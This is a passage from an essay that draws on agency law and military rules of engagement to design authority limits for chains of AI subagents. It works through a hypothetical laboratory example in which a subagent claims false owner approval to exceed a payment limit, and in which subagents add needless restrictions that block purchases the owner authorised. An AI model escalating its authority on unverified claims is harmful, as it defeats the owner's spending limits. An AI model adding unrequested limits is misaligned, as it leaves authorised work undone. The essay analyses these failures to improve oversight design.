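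Fraser won because the trustees had left it to the division to tell members what had happened to their money, even though the head of the division had never claimed to have approved the transfer himself. Lord Sumption compared the division head to a company secretary, who cannot take the board's decisions but normally tells outsiders what they are. In a large organisation, a few senior people may approve transactions while many others announce the approvals. If members could not rely on those announcements, each would need a letter from the trustees.

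On this reading, the outcome depends on whether the principal gave the agent the job of reporting other people's decisions. The trustees had plainly done so. Mundogas had not given Magelssen the job of certifying exceptions to the limits on his own authority, and Armagas got its assurance from a broker on its own side. The principle is sound, and Lord Sumption was right that it does not contradict *Armagas*.

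It is less clear whether the facts of *First Energy* satisfy it. The main evidence that the bank had made Jamison its messenger was the post he held, and a similar inference from Magelssen's post had failed. First Energy had also received an earlier offer, for £2 million over five years, signed by the bank's managing director and an assistant director, so it had some idea of what a commitment from head office looked like.

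The Singapore Court of Appeal examined both cases in 2011, after Chia, the finance manager of a brewing company, fraudulently obtained loans in the company's name by giving banks forged board resolutions. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken AB v Asia Pacific Breweries (Singapore) Pte Ltd* puts the banks' losses at S$117.1 million, of which they recovered just under S$30 million. The banks relied on *First Energy* to argue that a senior finance officer has apparent authority to report what the board has approved.

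The court rejected the argument. It found that First Energy could not practically have checked with London every statement a Manchester manager made, but that Armagas could have asked Mundogas, and the banks could easily have reached the brewer's directors. Jamison also ran an office and had wide responsibilities, while Chia's title of "finance manager" did not imply any specific authority. A director of another company in the brewer's group had told one bank that Chia was the right person to talk to about borrowing. That was not enough, because discussing a loan is different from certifying that the board has accepted it.

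The banks had missed many warnings. Chia refused every request by one bank to meet the company's directors, and later had its letters sent to a post office box. He signed another bank's loan documents in his car in the bank's car park. Staff at both banks did not properly follow their procedures for verifying documents.

The judges also doubted that *First Energy* was consistent with *Armagas*. As Koh and Bull explain, the judges thought that a statement that the principal has approved a deal is central to the agency relationship. If an agent's word on approval is final, the agent can in practice approve the deal. The judges left open whether Singapore should follow *First Energy*, which the Privy Council endorsed the following year.

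Another critic, Sarah Worthington, accepts that such reports can bind the principal but objects to the remedy. In a 2017 article that Leow discusses, she argued that a person who relies on a false report should normally recover only what that reliance cost. Suppose supplier A spends £600 preparing the £15,000 order after someone whose job is to report approvals wrongly tells it that the owner has agreed. Worthington would give it £600, not the £3,000 profit it expected. A deputy judge agreed with her in *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (2019). Sidley's *English High Court Confirms High Bar for Reliance on Apparent Authority* (2019) explains that the case concerned a disputed letter signed by a bank's relationship manager.

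Leow replies that apparent authority is a form of estoppel, the rule that also stops some owners from denying a seller's right to sell. It stops the principal from denying that the statement was true, so the court has to proceed as if approval had been given and cannot take a middle course. She adds that outsiders often have little measurable loss beyond the chance to do something else. Fraser, for example, could hardly have proved what he would have earned by leaving his pension where it was, so Worthington's remedy might have left him with very little.

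### "The owner has approved this"

In the laboratory, the purchasing subagent finds that only supplier C has a reagent in stock. It sends the payment subagent an invoice for £2,300 with the message "The owner has approved this." Neither subagent is authorised to pay supplier C, and the payment subagent has a limit of £1,200.

The purchasing subagent cannot approve the payment, because it cannot grant authority it does not have. Its message only reports that the owner has approved. If the report is true, the payment subagent has new authority directly from the owner. A false report gives it no new authority, even if it was sent by mistake. The purchasing subagent may have misread a message from the owner about a different invoice, or accepted a claim in an email from supplier C.

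*First Energy* is a poor guide to what the payment subagent should do, because the court was deciding who should bear a loss after an outsider had relied on a bank's manager. The payment subagent can still avoid the loss by checking first, which the owner would much prefer.

The owner could give the coordinator the job of passing on approvals, as the trustees did with the benefits division. But if the payment subagent then releases £15,000 on the coordinator's word that the owner approved it, the coordinator's £10,000 limit has little practical effect, even though each grant might still fit inside the one above it. The Singapore judges' worry about messengers therefore matters more in a chain that depends on limits.

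The payment subagent can act safely if it checks the approval against something the purchasing subagent cannot alter, such as a record only the owner can write to. The record should identify the payee, the amount and the invoice, so that approval of one purchase cannot be used for another. It should also expire, and the payment service should mark it as used after sending the money. If there is no record, the payment subagent should ask the owner directly. One of Chia's banks sent its letters to the address he chose, so the payment subagent should not use a contact address or link that the purchasing subagent supplied.

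Checking everything this way would be wasteful. If the purchasing subagent reports that the owner wants prices in euros, the payment subagent can believe it, because a mistake would waste only a few seconds. Proof is more necessary when a mistake would do more harm or the act would be harder to undo. It is also more necessary when the report would lift a limit on the agent making it, as in *Armagas*.

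### Instructions, labels and proof

AI developers also try to train models to treat such messages with care. The core of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is a "Chain of Command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes this as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Under a clause that OpenAI quotes on its alignment blog, models should follow instructions from the system, developer and user "except for those that conflict with a higher-authority instruction".

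The original 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked tools below users. By default, models were to treat any instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool output "as information rather than instructions" (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Under that rule, if another agent's message arrives as tool output, its claim that the owner has approved something is evidence of what the owner wants but has no authority of its own. Claude Code's warning above each subagent's report has much the same purpose.

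This protection depends on developers' software labeling each message with the correct role, such as "user" or "tool", because the ranking applies to roles. If the software passes on another agent's message as though the user had written it, the model has little basis for treating it differently from a real user message. The developer has then done something close to what the Hungarian bank did when it put Jamison in charge of an office. Developers have many such messages to label. In the trial version of OpenAI's multi-agent service, one root agent can start a tree of subagents that message one another.

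A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI has built 596 test prompts that cover 225 points in the Model Spec, each with a short scoring guide. The prompts are brief conversations, so they suit testing whether a model accepts a bare claim of approval from a source without authority. They are less suited to testing how it handles approvals that arrive after weeks of routine, accurate messages. Similarly, one of the banks that Chia deceived had dealt with him for years.

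*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders rely on proof instead of appearances. The user issues a digitally signed credential that lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The credential also states the agent's limits, so supplier A would see the £10,000 limit before accepting an order.

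In one of their examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had the doctor's abilities and gives it every record, including a video it cannot process. The agent makes a recommendation from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

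South and colleagues also want AI agents to check each other's credentials. When a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent, each should verify whom the other represents, so that an impostor can't submit false claims in the hospital's name. This check would not be enough for the payment subagent. It can already identify the purchasing subagent as the laboratory's, but it needs proof that the owner approved this invoice.

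Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it. A junior technician with access to the laboratory's systems might issue the coordinator a credential for £50,000. The signature would be genuine and each later grant could be narrower than the one before, but the owner would never have agreed to any of it. Supplier A would then have to argue that the laboratory, by letting the technician issue credentials, made the technician appear authorised to do so.

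## Rules of engagement that subordinates may tighten but not loosen

A technician who issues the coordinator a £50,000 credential has raised the laboratory's spending limit without authority. Armed forces guard against the same mistake in their rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force. American commanders may generally tighten these rules but not loosen them.

These rules do more than repeat the law. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the 2020 *Operational Law Handbook* for American military lawyers, explains that a government worried about world opinion may rule out targets or weapons that the laws of war would allow. A commander may limit units on a training exercise abroad to self-defence, to make clear that they are there to train. The rules also guide commanders who must make decisions when they cannot reach their superiors.

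### Nine levels of command

American rules of engagement start from a standing instruction, CJCSI 3121.01B. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issued it on 13 June 2005 with the Secretary of Defense's approval. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom of information request.

Public evidence suggests the instruction is still in force. The 2020 handbook called it current, and Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* dated its latest revision to 2005. On 2 March 2026, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the operation against Iran. Three days later, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described the 2005 instruction as the main reference.

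The standing rules are general, so each headquarters adapts them to its own mission. Just Security quotes Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, who wrote that the rules "undergo amplification at as many as nine subordinate levels of authority". In an army deployment, these levels are the combatant command (which runs operations in a whole region), the joint task force, the division, the brigade, the battalion, the company, the platoon, the squad and the team.

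Just Security compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, because a soldier's rules fit inside the immediate commander's, which fit inside those of the next commander up. This is the non-increase rule, with the Secretary's approved rules as the root grant. Neither the Secretary nor anyone below can permit what the laws of war forbid.

The rules change form as they pass down the chain of command. In a typical deployment of the early 1990s, each headquarters down to the battalion wrote them into formal orders, and leaders below that passed them on by word of mouth. Soldiers also carried a pocket card summarising the main points. The handbook warns that nobody can stop to read a card in a crisis, so troops have to learn the rules in training.

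When the rules change, units may still follow old copies. Headquarters number their messages so that units can tell which is the latest, and the handbook suggests printing new cards on different-coloured stock or dating each one. An AI subagent that started work before the owner changed a limit could likewise follow the old limit if it has only its task message to rely on.

### Supplemental measures

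Commanders adapt the standing rules mostly through numbered additions called supplemental measures. The instruction's opening pages describe measures 001–099, which need the Secretary's approval, and measures 100–599, which let commanders limit the use of force.

That summary is slightly too simple, because the dividing line between permissive and restrictive measures is closer to 200 than to 100. A later part of the instruction assigns measures 100–199 to combatant commanders and those from 200 upwards to the commanders below them. According to the handbook, measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander generally permit something otherwise off limits, while those delegated further down are all restrictive.

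| Measures | Who may put them into effect | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | the President or the Secretary | permits | protecting and evacuating citizens of other countries |
| 100–199 | combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds them | permits | using pepper spray to protect a task force's people and buildings |
| 200–599 | subordinate commanders, unless a higher commander withholds them | restricts | staying 50 nautical miles from a coast |

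When troops are unsure whether an act is allowed, commanders may also use a measure to state that it is. This adds no authority if the existing rules already permitted the act, but it can stop a unit from holding back unnecessarily.

A commander who can only remove permissions cannot break the non-increase rule. If Lₖ is the set of acts that the kth commander forbids, then

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∖ Lₖ,

which is a subset of Aₖ₋₁ whatever Lₖ contains. Nobody has to compare two separately written grants, a task that programs often find difficult.

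Claude Code's subagents get their tools by the same kind of subtraction. This method is weak because the user has to think of everything worth removing, such as the command line as well as the editing tool.

### A task force restricts unobserved fire

The handbook illustrates the process with indirect fire, which comes from weapons such as mortars and howitzers whose crews usually cannot see the target. The fire is unobserved if nobody else is watching where the shells land.

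Suppose a joint task force receives rules from its combatant command that do not mention unobserved indirect fire. Its units may use it, within the laws of war, because the standing rules allow any lawful tactic that nobody has restricted. The task force commander thinks it too dangerous, perhaps because there are villages nearby, and adds a restrictive measure to the force's rules. The brigades and battalions below must comply with it and may add limits of their own, but they may not cancel it.

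The commander may do this without permission but must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, "as soon as practicable". This duty covers restrictions placed at any level on rules that the Secretary approved. If time is critical, the commander notifies the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time. Combatant commanders must also report any supplemental measures they put into effect that do not need the Secretary's approval.

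A restriction is worth reporting even though it cannot take anyone outside the approved rules. The Secretary approved those rules with a mission in mind, and may be counting on a weapon or tactic that units on the ground can no longer use. Similarly, if the coordinator leaves supplier C out of the purchasing subagent's grant, the laboratory owner still expects orders to go to C when A and B run out of stock. A short notice from the coordinator would prevent a puzzling delay.

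It can be hard to tell what counts as a restriction. In Mogadishu in October 1993, what American leaders called "mission guidance" stopped troops from patrolling the streets, although the official rules of engagement had not changed. An order like that could easily fall outside a duty to report new rules.

In June 2026, Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, sent commanders a memo about protecting civilians. A spokesman called it a "general reminder to the force", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). A reminder of existing law does not remove any permissions, though a cautious officer might act as if it did.

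Higher commanders can also bar subordinates from tightening the rules, as happened in Afghanistan in 2010. Restrictions on a mission do not take away a unit commander's right to defend the unit.

### Asking for wider authority

A commander who finds the rules too restrictive sends a request up the chain of command. The instruction includes a sample request in which a task force asks its combatant command for measure 110, which would let it use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. The stated reason is a high crime rate in the area.

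The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with power to approve it, but any headquarters on the way may refuse it. If a battalion asks for something that only the Secretary can permit, the brigade can refuse without the Secretary considering it. This spares senior officials many weak requests, but a good request can also fail because one officer in the middle disliked it.

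The sample request partly guards against this, because the task force sends copies not only to its own combatant command but also to the Secretary and the Chairman, who can see that a unit asked for more authority even if the command refuses. A battalion's request might not reach them.

The handbook advises military lawyers to explain why the existing rules don't suit the mission. The people who wrote those rules thought carefully about them and will not change them without a good reason, such as a task that nobody foresaw. The handbook also recommends staying in touch with lawyers at higher headquarters, who can help with borderline requests and discourage hopeless ones. Sometimes those lawyers find that the unit already has the authority it wants.

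A request to loosen a limit has to go up to whoever imposed it. If a brigade wants to fire mortars at an empty hillside without an observer, it can ask the task force commander, who added the observer requirement and can lift it. If the Secretary had imposed the requirement, the task force commander could only pass the request on or refuse it.

Two of the instruction's other sample messages show a commander lifting a limit in this way. During a fictional border conflict between two countries, Purple and Yellow, US Southern Command orders its forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. When the fighting dies down, it lifts that limit because its forces now need to watch ships from a third country, Orange. Southern Command loosens its own rules for its subordinates but does not go beyond what its superiors allow.

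A commander therefore may not loosen limits set from above, but may reverse limits added lower down. Similarly, the laboratory's coordinator could restore supplier C, which the owner approved, but only the owner could add supplier D.

### What happens when the rules don't mention something

The standing rules of engagement are permissive by default. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless an approved measure restricts it or it requires approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander. The handbook reminds lawyers that a unit need not ask permission to use each weapon it has.

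The same instruction contains a second set of rules with the opposite default, the standing rules for the use of force. Any specific weapon or tactic that these rules do not approve needs the Secretary's approval. The rules cover troops who help civilian authorities inside the United States, troops who defend the country on land, and guards at American military bases anywhere.

Let U be the set of lawful acts open to a commander, R the acts reserved for a superior's approval, G the reserved acts that a superior has approved, and L the acts that anyone in the chain has restricted. Under the rules of engagement, the commander may do anything in

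((U ∖ R) ∪ G) ∖ L.

For the use-of-force rules, let S be the set of acts that the rules approve and H any further acts that the Secretary has approved. The commander may do anything in

(S ∪ H) ∖ L.

An act that nobody thought of is in U but in none of the other sets, so only the first formula permits it. Both formulas obey the non-increase rule, because a subordinate can only add to L.

The choice of default probably reflects the harm a mistake could do. In combat abroad, the enemy will do things that no planner predicted, and a unit that stops to ask for permission may lose people while it waits. At home, troops are much more likely to face civilians, and police can handle most threats. The domestic rules therefore normally allow force only as a last resort, and they forbid warning shots except to protect naval vessels.

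In the laboratory, the default matters whenever the purchasing subagent thinks of something the owner never mentioned.

| What the subagent wants to do | If allowed unless restricted | If forbidden unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask supplier B for a free sample | The sample arrives without troubling anyone | The owner has to answer a trivial question |
| Join supplier A's discount scheme, which renews every year | The laboratory may have to pay again next spring | The owner can refuse before signing up |
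| Send supplier A last year's purchase records to get a better price | The supplier has the records even if the owner objects | The owner can keep the records private |

A permissive default works well for comparing prices or reading catalogues, where a wrong guess wastes little and is easy to correct. Spending money, signing contracts and disclosing records are better restricted to a list of approved acts. The military argument for a permissive default is also weaker in a laboratory, because the subagent can usually reach the owner and often wait for an answer. The argument is somewhat stronger if the owner is asleep when a freezer fails, so a sensible owner would list a few emergency steps in advance.

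The laboratory's root grant already combines the two defaults. It names the suppliers and caps the spending, so the coordinator may not pay anyone else or spend more. But it doesn't specify how to choose between suppliers, so the coordinator can reasonably use its own judgment there.

### The 2025 directive on airstrikes

In February 2025, Hegseth met leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive easing limits on airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the directive gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to target and reduced White House oversight. The directive changed the policy on approving strikes but left the 2005 standing rules of engagement in place.

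Under President Biden, planned strikes went through military lawyers, the Joint Staff and the executive branch, and typically targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. CBS describes the policy as similar to President Obama's. A leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 found that each needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and that a single objection stopped the operation.

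Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, wrote in March 2025 that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. The directive therefore gave commanders a wider choice of targets and let them approve some strikes that had previously needed Washington's decision. Africa Command could not have given itself either power, because under the one-way rule only its superiors could loosen the limits.

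A defence official told Ceder that the change was partly a response to military leaders' complaints that the White House had been too involved in approving strikes, and that targets could escape while commanders waited for approval. An official who spoke to CBS News thought the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but said it also raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, although Hegseth publicly confirmed the CBS report with the word "Correct". CBS could not establish whether other regional commands had received the directive, or whether earlier safeguards, such as confirming a target's identity from two independent kinds of intelligence, still applied.

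Ceder also noticed how the directive might combine with the order President Trump had signed on 20 January designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Because the new permission depended on a target's designation, adding cartels to the list also widened the range of people commanders could strike without asking the White House.

The same thing can happen in the laboratory if the purchasing subagent's grant covers "any supplier on the approved list", because whoever edits the list can widen the grant without changing its wording. A grant that names suppliers A and B stays the same until someone issues a new one. Referring to the list saves work, but the owner then has to protect the list as carefully as the credentials.

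Defaults also affect how quickly a change at the top reaches the bottom. When the Secretary lifts a restriction under the permissive standing rules, every unit below is freed from it at once, unless another commander has added a similar limit. But if the laboratory owner raises the coordinator's limit from £10,000 to £15,000, the purchasing subagent still has only £4,000 until the coordinator gives it more. This delay guards against an error at the top, but it can be a nuisance when the change is urgent.

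### Rules for allied forces

NATO also keeps decisions to widen the rules near the top. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves the rules of engagement for the alliance's operations, and commanders who want more freedom have to ask for it. Member governments can add restrictions, known as national caveats, for their own troops. A NATO commander cannot override a caveat, so the troops may do only what the alliance and their own government both allow.

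American forces under a multinational commander follow the multinational rules for the mission if the Secretary has authorised this. When they serve alongside allies but remain under American command, the standing instruction requires them to try to agree on common rules. If that fails, they use the American rules and must tell their partners before the operation begins.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) gave partner countries a framework for comparing their rules. Its drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American armed forces. *Rules of Engagement* suggests that planners work through this framework one rule at a time before a joint exercise and make a table showing where the countries agree and where their differences might cause trouble.

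An AI agent from an outside company can be in the same position as a soldier with a national caveat. Suppose the laboratory hires an agent to pay invoices of up to £1,200, but the company that runs it forbids its agents to pay more than £500. The agent may pay only up to £500, and the coordinator needs to find that out before assigning it a £1,200 invoice.

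## When added restrictions do harm

Letting every subordinate add limits is safe if the only danger is someone doing too much. But the laboratory owner also wants the work done, and if several agents each add a small limit, together they can prevent that without noticing.

### Small cuts at every level

Suppose the laboratory needs a £5,000 batch of antibodies. The coordinator can spend up to £10,000, and the job passes down a chain of four subagents. At each handover, the delegating agent holds back a fifth of its limit for unexpected costs.

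| Agent | Spending limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | £10,000 |
| First subagent | £8,000 |
| Second subagent | £6,400 |
| Third subagent | £5,120 |
| Fourth subagent | £4,096 |

The fourth subagent cannot place the order, although the owner allowed twice the price and no agent cut the limit by more than a fifth. If each of n handovers removes a fraction c of a limit B, the last agent has B(1 − c)ⁿ. A cut of one tenth at each of nine levels leaves 39% of the original limit. Deadlines also move earlier with each handover. If the owner's deadline is 31 March and four agents each reserve five days, the last one has to order by 11 March.

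Limits of different kinds can eliminate the options even faster. The owner approves suppliers A, B and C. The coordinator drops C because it is slow, and the purchasing subagent drops B because its prices have risen. The next subagent requires delivery within a week, which A can't manage. Each decision is reasonable, but together they leave no supplier to buy from. A program that checks the non-increase rule would report no violation, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

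To catch this, the program would also need a lower bound. If N is the set of acts that the last agent needs for its job, the full test is

N ⊆ Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁.

The left-hand half is harder to check, because someone has to know what the job will need, and that may not be clear until the work has started.

A single added limit can also defeat the owner's purpose. Suppose the laboratory's freezer fails at two in the morning. The owner has authorised emergency purchases of up to £500 to save the samples, so the coordinator asks the purchasing subagent to get dry ice. The purchasing subagent passes the job to a booking subagent and adds its usual condition that every order needs two quotes. Only one courier answers, and it quotes £180. The booking subagent waits for a second quote, and the samples thaw. No agent exceeded its authority, so a log of violations would be empty, even though the agents failed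 to make a purchase the owner had authorised for this situation.

### The Marine barracks in Beirut

On 23 October 1983 a truck bomb destroyed a US Marine battalion's headquarters at Beirut airport and killed 241 American military personnel. The Marines belonged to a multinational force there to help the Lebanese government regain control of the city. The official inquiry (DOD Commission, 1983) traced how the rules on using force had reached the sentries.

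European Command, the American headquarters for the region, had issued the original rules in September 1982, when most people in the area welcomed the Marines. The rules allowed force in self-defence and defined a hostile act as an attack with a weapon. In April 1983 a bomb wrecked the American embassy. The Marine commander asked for specific rules to protect the buildings that the embassy staff had moved into, and got them within a week. Marines guarding those buildings could now treat an attempt to break through a barrier as a hostile act.

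They carried these rules on a blue card. Marines at the airport carried a white card, which had no such provision and required them to call local forces to help in any self-defence. The white card required sentries to keep a loaded magazine in the rifle, with no round in the chamber. But the Marine commander barred magazines at the posts inside the compound because he feared that an accidental shot would injure a civilian at the airport, which was still open to about 2,400 passengers a day. His order gave nobody more authority, so it complied with the non-increase rule. Every Marine the commission interviewed was worried about the order.

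The truck drove through the wire between two of those interior posts. One sentry immediately suspected a bomb, inserted a magazine, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside the building.

The commission concluded that the mission statement, the original rules and the two cards had "contributed to a mind-set" that made the Marines less ready for such an attack. Within a day of the bombing, the local command asked permission to fire on speeding vehicles that ignored signals to stop. European Command replied that the existing rules already allowed this, and gave a similar answer in November to a request for authority to stop intruders. The Marine commander had plainly read the rules differently, so the Marines had been working under a limit that European Command did not believe it had set.

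Loaded rifles might not have saved the building. The commission could not determine whether full compliance with the alert procedures would have prevented the disaster. The bomb would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had exploded on the road, about 330 feet away.

The commission also found several causes that had little to do with the rules. The battalion commander had housed about 350 people in one building and relaxed the alert procedures. The force had received many warnings about car bombs, but none specific enough to act on. Senior officers visited without recommending better security, partly because they thought it improper to tell the local commander how to protect his force. A separate congressional inquiry, described in Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing*, also blamed slack security and poor intelligence gathering.

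### The Afghan directive of 2009

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, restricted airstrikes and artillery fire near homes. He argued that killing civilians helped the Taliban recruit. His directive stated that commanders could still defend their troops when they had no other effective option.

Many soldiers thought the restrictions went too far. Christopher Amore, a lawyer and former army captain, collected some of their complaints in a 2013 article also called *Rules of Engagement*. One unit came under mortar fire at night and asked for an illumination shell, which lights up the ground and drops only an empty canister. Headquarters refused because of the risk of damage. When the same unit later asked for smoke to hide its position, headquarters had the shells aimed a kilometre from the requested spot. A Marine lieutenant said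 he had almost stopped asking for air support in firefights because he spent too long on the radio justifying it.

These accounts, which Amore took from newspapers, don't establish which level of command had made the rules so strict. But the lieutenant's remark suggests that people stop asking once they expect a refusal, so a count of rejected requests will understate how much a restriction hinders them.

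### The ambush at Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed about 100 Afghan troops and American advisers at the village of Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. Three Marines, a Navy medic, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter died, and an American soldier died of his wounds the next month. Dakota Meyer, a Marine who received the Medal of Honor for rescuing others that day, later recalled hearing a trapped lieutenant plead for artillery. Headquarters told the lieutenant that the target was too close to the village.

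Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a republished news report, says military investigators found that McChrystal's directive had not caused the lack of artillery support, although officers involved in the battle believed it had.

The investigators put much of the blame on the operations centre at a nearby base. The base commander was on leave, his deputy was elsewhere, and the two most senior officers present kept leaving the room. Artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and did not fire again until the afternoon. An officer refused to send a helicopter gunship that was minutes away, because the requests had not gone through brigade headquarters and the helicopter was assigned to another operation. The investigators called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" and "devastating in its consequences".

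Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) adds that the right people had not taken part in planning fire and air support. According to a passage quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010), a sergeant responsible for artillery support and an air controller tried to help early in the battle, but "both were overruled by higher echelons".

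Amore still thinks the battle illustrates the effect of McChrystal's rules, and notes that the investigators found many leaders felt constrained by them. The two views are partly compatible, because the directive left room to defend troops in danger, but officers who believed otherwise might have hesitated anyway. The investigators had better evidence than Amore about what happened in the operations centre, and they put more weight on absent leaders and rigid procedure than on the directive.

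### Petraeus stops further tightening

General David Petraeus took over ISAF, the NATO-led force, in the summer of 2010 and issued a new directive on 1 August. ISAF's release *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) includes the unusual statement that subordinate commanders "are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval".

The Associated Press (2010) inferred from the new directive that some lower commanders had misinterpreted McChrystal's guidance and made their own rules stricter than necessary. ISAF (2010) said more cautiously in a second release that the new text clarified areas that "may have led to misperceptions". Neither source listed the extra rules, so the public evidence that lower commanders added them is mostly indirect.

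Petraeus kept most of McChrystal's caution. Before approving artillery or an airstrike, a commander still had to determine that no civilians were present. If that was impossible, the commander could approve it only under two conditions, both secret, that concerned the risk to NATO-led and Afghan forces. For the guidance it covered, the order changed the rule for subordinates from Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁ to

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁, unless Petraeus approved a further limit.

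This should have made the rules more consistent across the country, but an officer who knew a valley well now needed permission to impose a more cautious rule there.

### Did restraint protect civilians?

Amore compares figures for the first half of 2010, nearly all of which fell under McChrystal's command, with those for the first half of 2009. The figures on civilians come from the United Nations.

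| | Change |
|---|---|
| Civilians killed or injured by Afghan government and international forces | down 30% |
| Civilians killed in those forces' air attacks | down 64% |
| Civilians killed by insurgents | up 49%, to 920 |
| All civilians killed or injured | up 31% |
| NATO troops killed | up 105%, to 323 |

Deaths from air attacks fell even as the war became more violent. This is good evidence that the restrictions worked, because airstrikes were one of the main things McChrystal had limited.

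Amore draws the opposite lesson from the totals, arguing that the strict rules seem to have increased civilian casualties by letting insurgents exploit an over-disciplined force. He has some support from officers who said firefights lasted longer once the Taliban stopped expecting aircraft. But improvised bombs and suicide attacks killed 557 civilians in those six months, and refusing artillery to a patrol probably didn't cause most of those deaths. The United States was also sending about 30,000 more troops, which meant more fighting and more soldiers at risk. The figures therefore don't show that looser rules would have saved civilians overall. The Afghan evidence counts against limits that lower commanders added without good reason, but it fairly strongly supports the main restriction on airstrikes.

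### A permission that nobody can remove

American commanders can restrict almost anything except a unit's right to defend itself. Under the 2005 standing rules released by the Department of Defense, unit commanders "always retain" the right and the obligation to defend their units against an attack or a demonstrated intention to attack. This includes defending other American forces nearby.

Individual soldiers have less protection, because a unit commander may limit self-defence by members of the unit. One likely reason is that a single shot can endanger everyone. A patrol hiding from a much larger force may survive only if nobody fires, even at an enemy who has seen one of its members. Amore objects that this is a dramatic departure from the previous rules, from 2000, which called individual self-defence an inherent right. Some countries let higher authorities limit even a unit's self-defence.

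A protected permission of this kind acts as a floor under the chain. If F is the set of protected acts, every grant to a unit must satisfy

F ⊆ Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁,

and a commander's restriction is valid only if it removes nothing in F.

The floor protects permission to act but does not supply the means. The troops at Ganjgal were free to defend themselves and did so for hours, but other people controlled the artillery and helicopters. In Beirut, the white card let a sentry load a round in immediate self-defence, but he first had to insert a magazine, which left him little time to act as the truck sped past.

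### Martins on training

In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, a thesis he wrote as an army major, Martins (1994) argued that American forces relied too heavily on written rules and too little on training. He called this the "legislative" model, because headquarters drafted rules like statutes and expected soldiers to interpret them. People under stress have little capacity to interpret rules. Once shooting starts, he wrote, soldiers follow principles that "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds".

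Martins proposed a short set of standing rules that every soldier would practise in realistic scenarios. Units would add instructions for each mission in a standard format. He wanted to keep soldiers from both firing too readily and hesitating. In Somalia in February 1993, a platoon searching a village for weapons chased two men who ran away. Specialist James Mowris fired what he later described as a warning shot into the ground, and one of the men, Osman Asir, was killed. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, though a senior officer later set the conviction aside. His platoon had received no training on the written rules.

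The Somali case supports Martins well, but Beirut, his other main example, fits less easily. Although he describes the sentries' response as hesitant, the DOD Commission found that the guards it interviewed knew the requirements of their posts, and the sentry who took aim had recognised the threat at once. The U.S. Marine Corps' *US Marines In Lebanon 1982-1984* also describes how an earlier unit at the airport drilled repeatedly on the rules of engagement, including in "what if" sessions.

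Practice makes a rule easier to follow under pressure, whether or not the rule is a good one. More drills would not have put magazines in the rifles at the interior posts. They would have done little for the troops in the Ganjgal valley either, because officers elsewhere made the decisive refusals. Martins accepted that the bombing had several causes. His argument is strongest when a soldier has the means to act and a second or two to choose, and much weaker when a commander has already removed one of the choices.

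### Floors, reports and freezes for AI agents

The laboratory owner could list permissions that no agent may remove from a subagent's grant. Permission to stop work and permission to tell the owner about a problem are good candidates, since these acts cost little and rarely do harm. Permission to spend money in an emergency is riskier. If every subagent kept permission to spend £500 in an emergency, 20 subagents could spend £10,000 between them, and an attacker who took over any one could spend its £500.

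The military distinction between units and individuals suggests a safer arrangement. The owner could guarantee the emergency money to the coordinator alone, and guarantee every subagent a way to reach the coordinator. The booking subagent would then have reported that it had only one quote, and the coordinator could have bought the dry ice itself. Subagents should also be able to reach the owner without going through the agent whose limit is causing the trouble.

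A floor of protected acts is hard to combine with the stricter rule that Tomašev and colleagues favour, under which authority must shrink at every handover. Eventually an agent would have authority only for the protected acts, and could not delegate without breaking one of the two rules. It may be sensible for the chain to end there.

Software could easily meet a duty to report added limits, because a program can record each limit at the handover, along with the agent that added it and the reason. But if every limit produced a message, the owner would soon stop reading them. It would be more useful for the coordinator to compare the last agent's grant with the job before work begins. In the antibody example, that check would show that the £4,096 limit was below the £5,000 price. If a limit later blocks an act, the report should go to the agent that added the limit, because that agent can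 lift it. The purchasing subagent could have waived its two-quote requirement within seconds.

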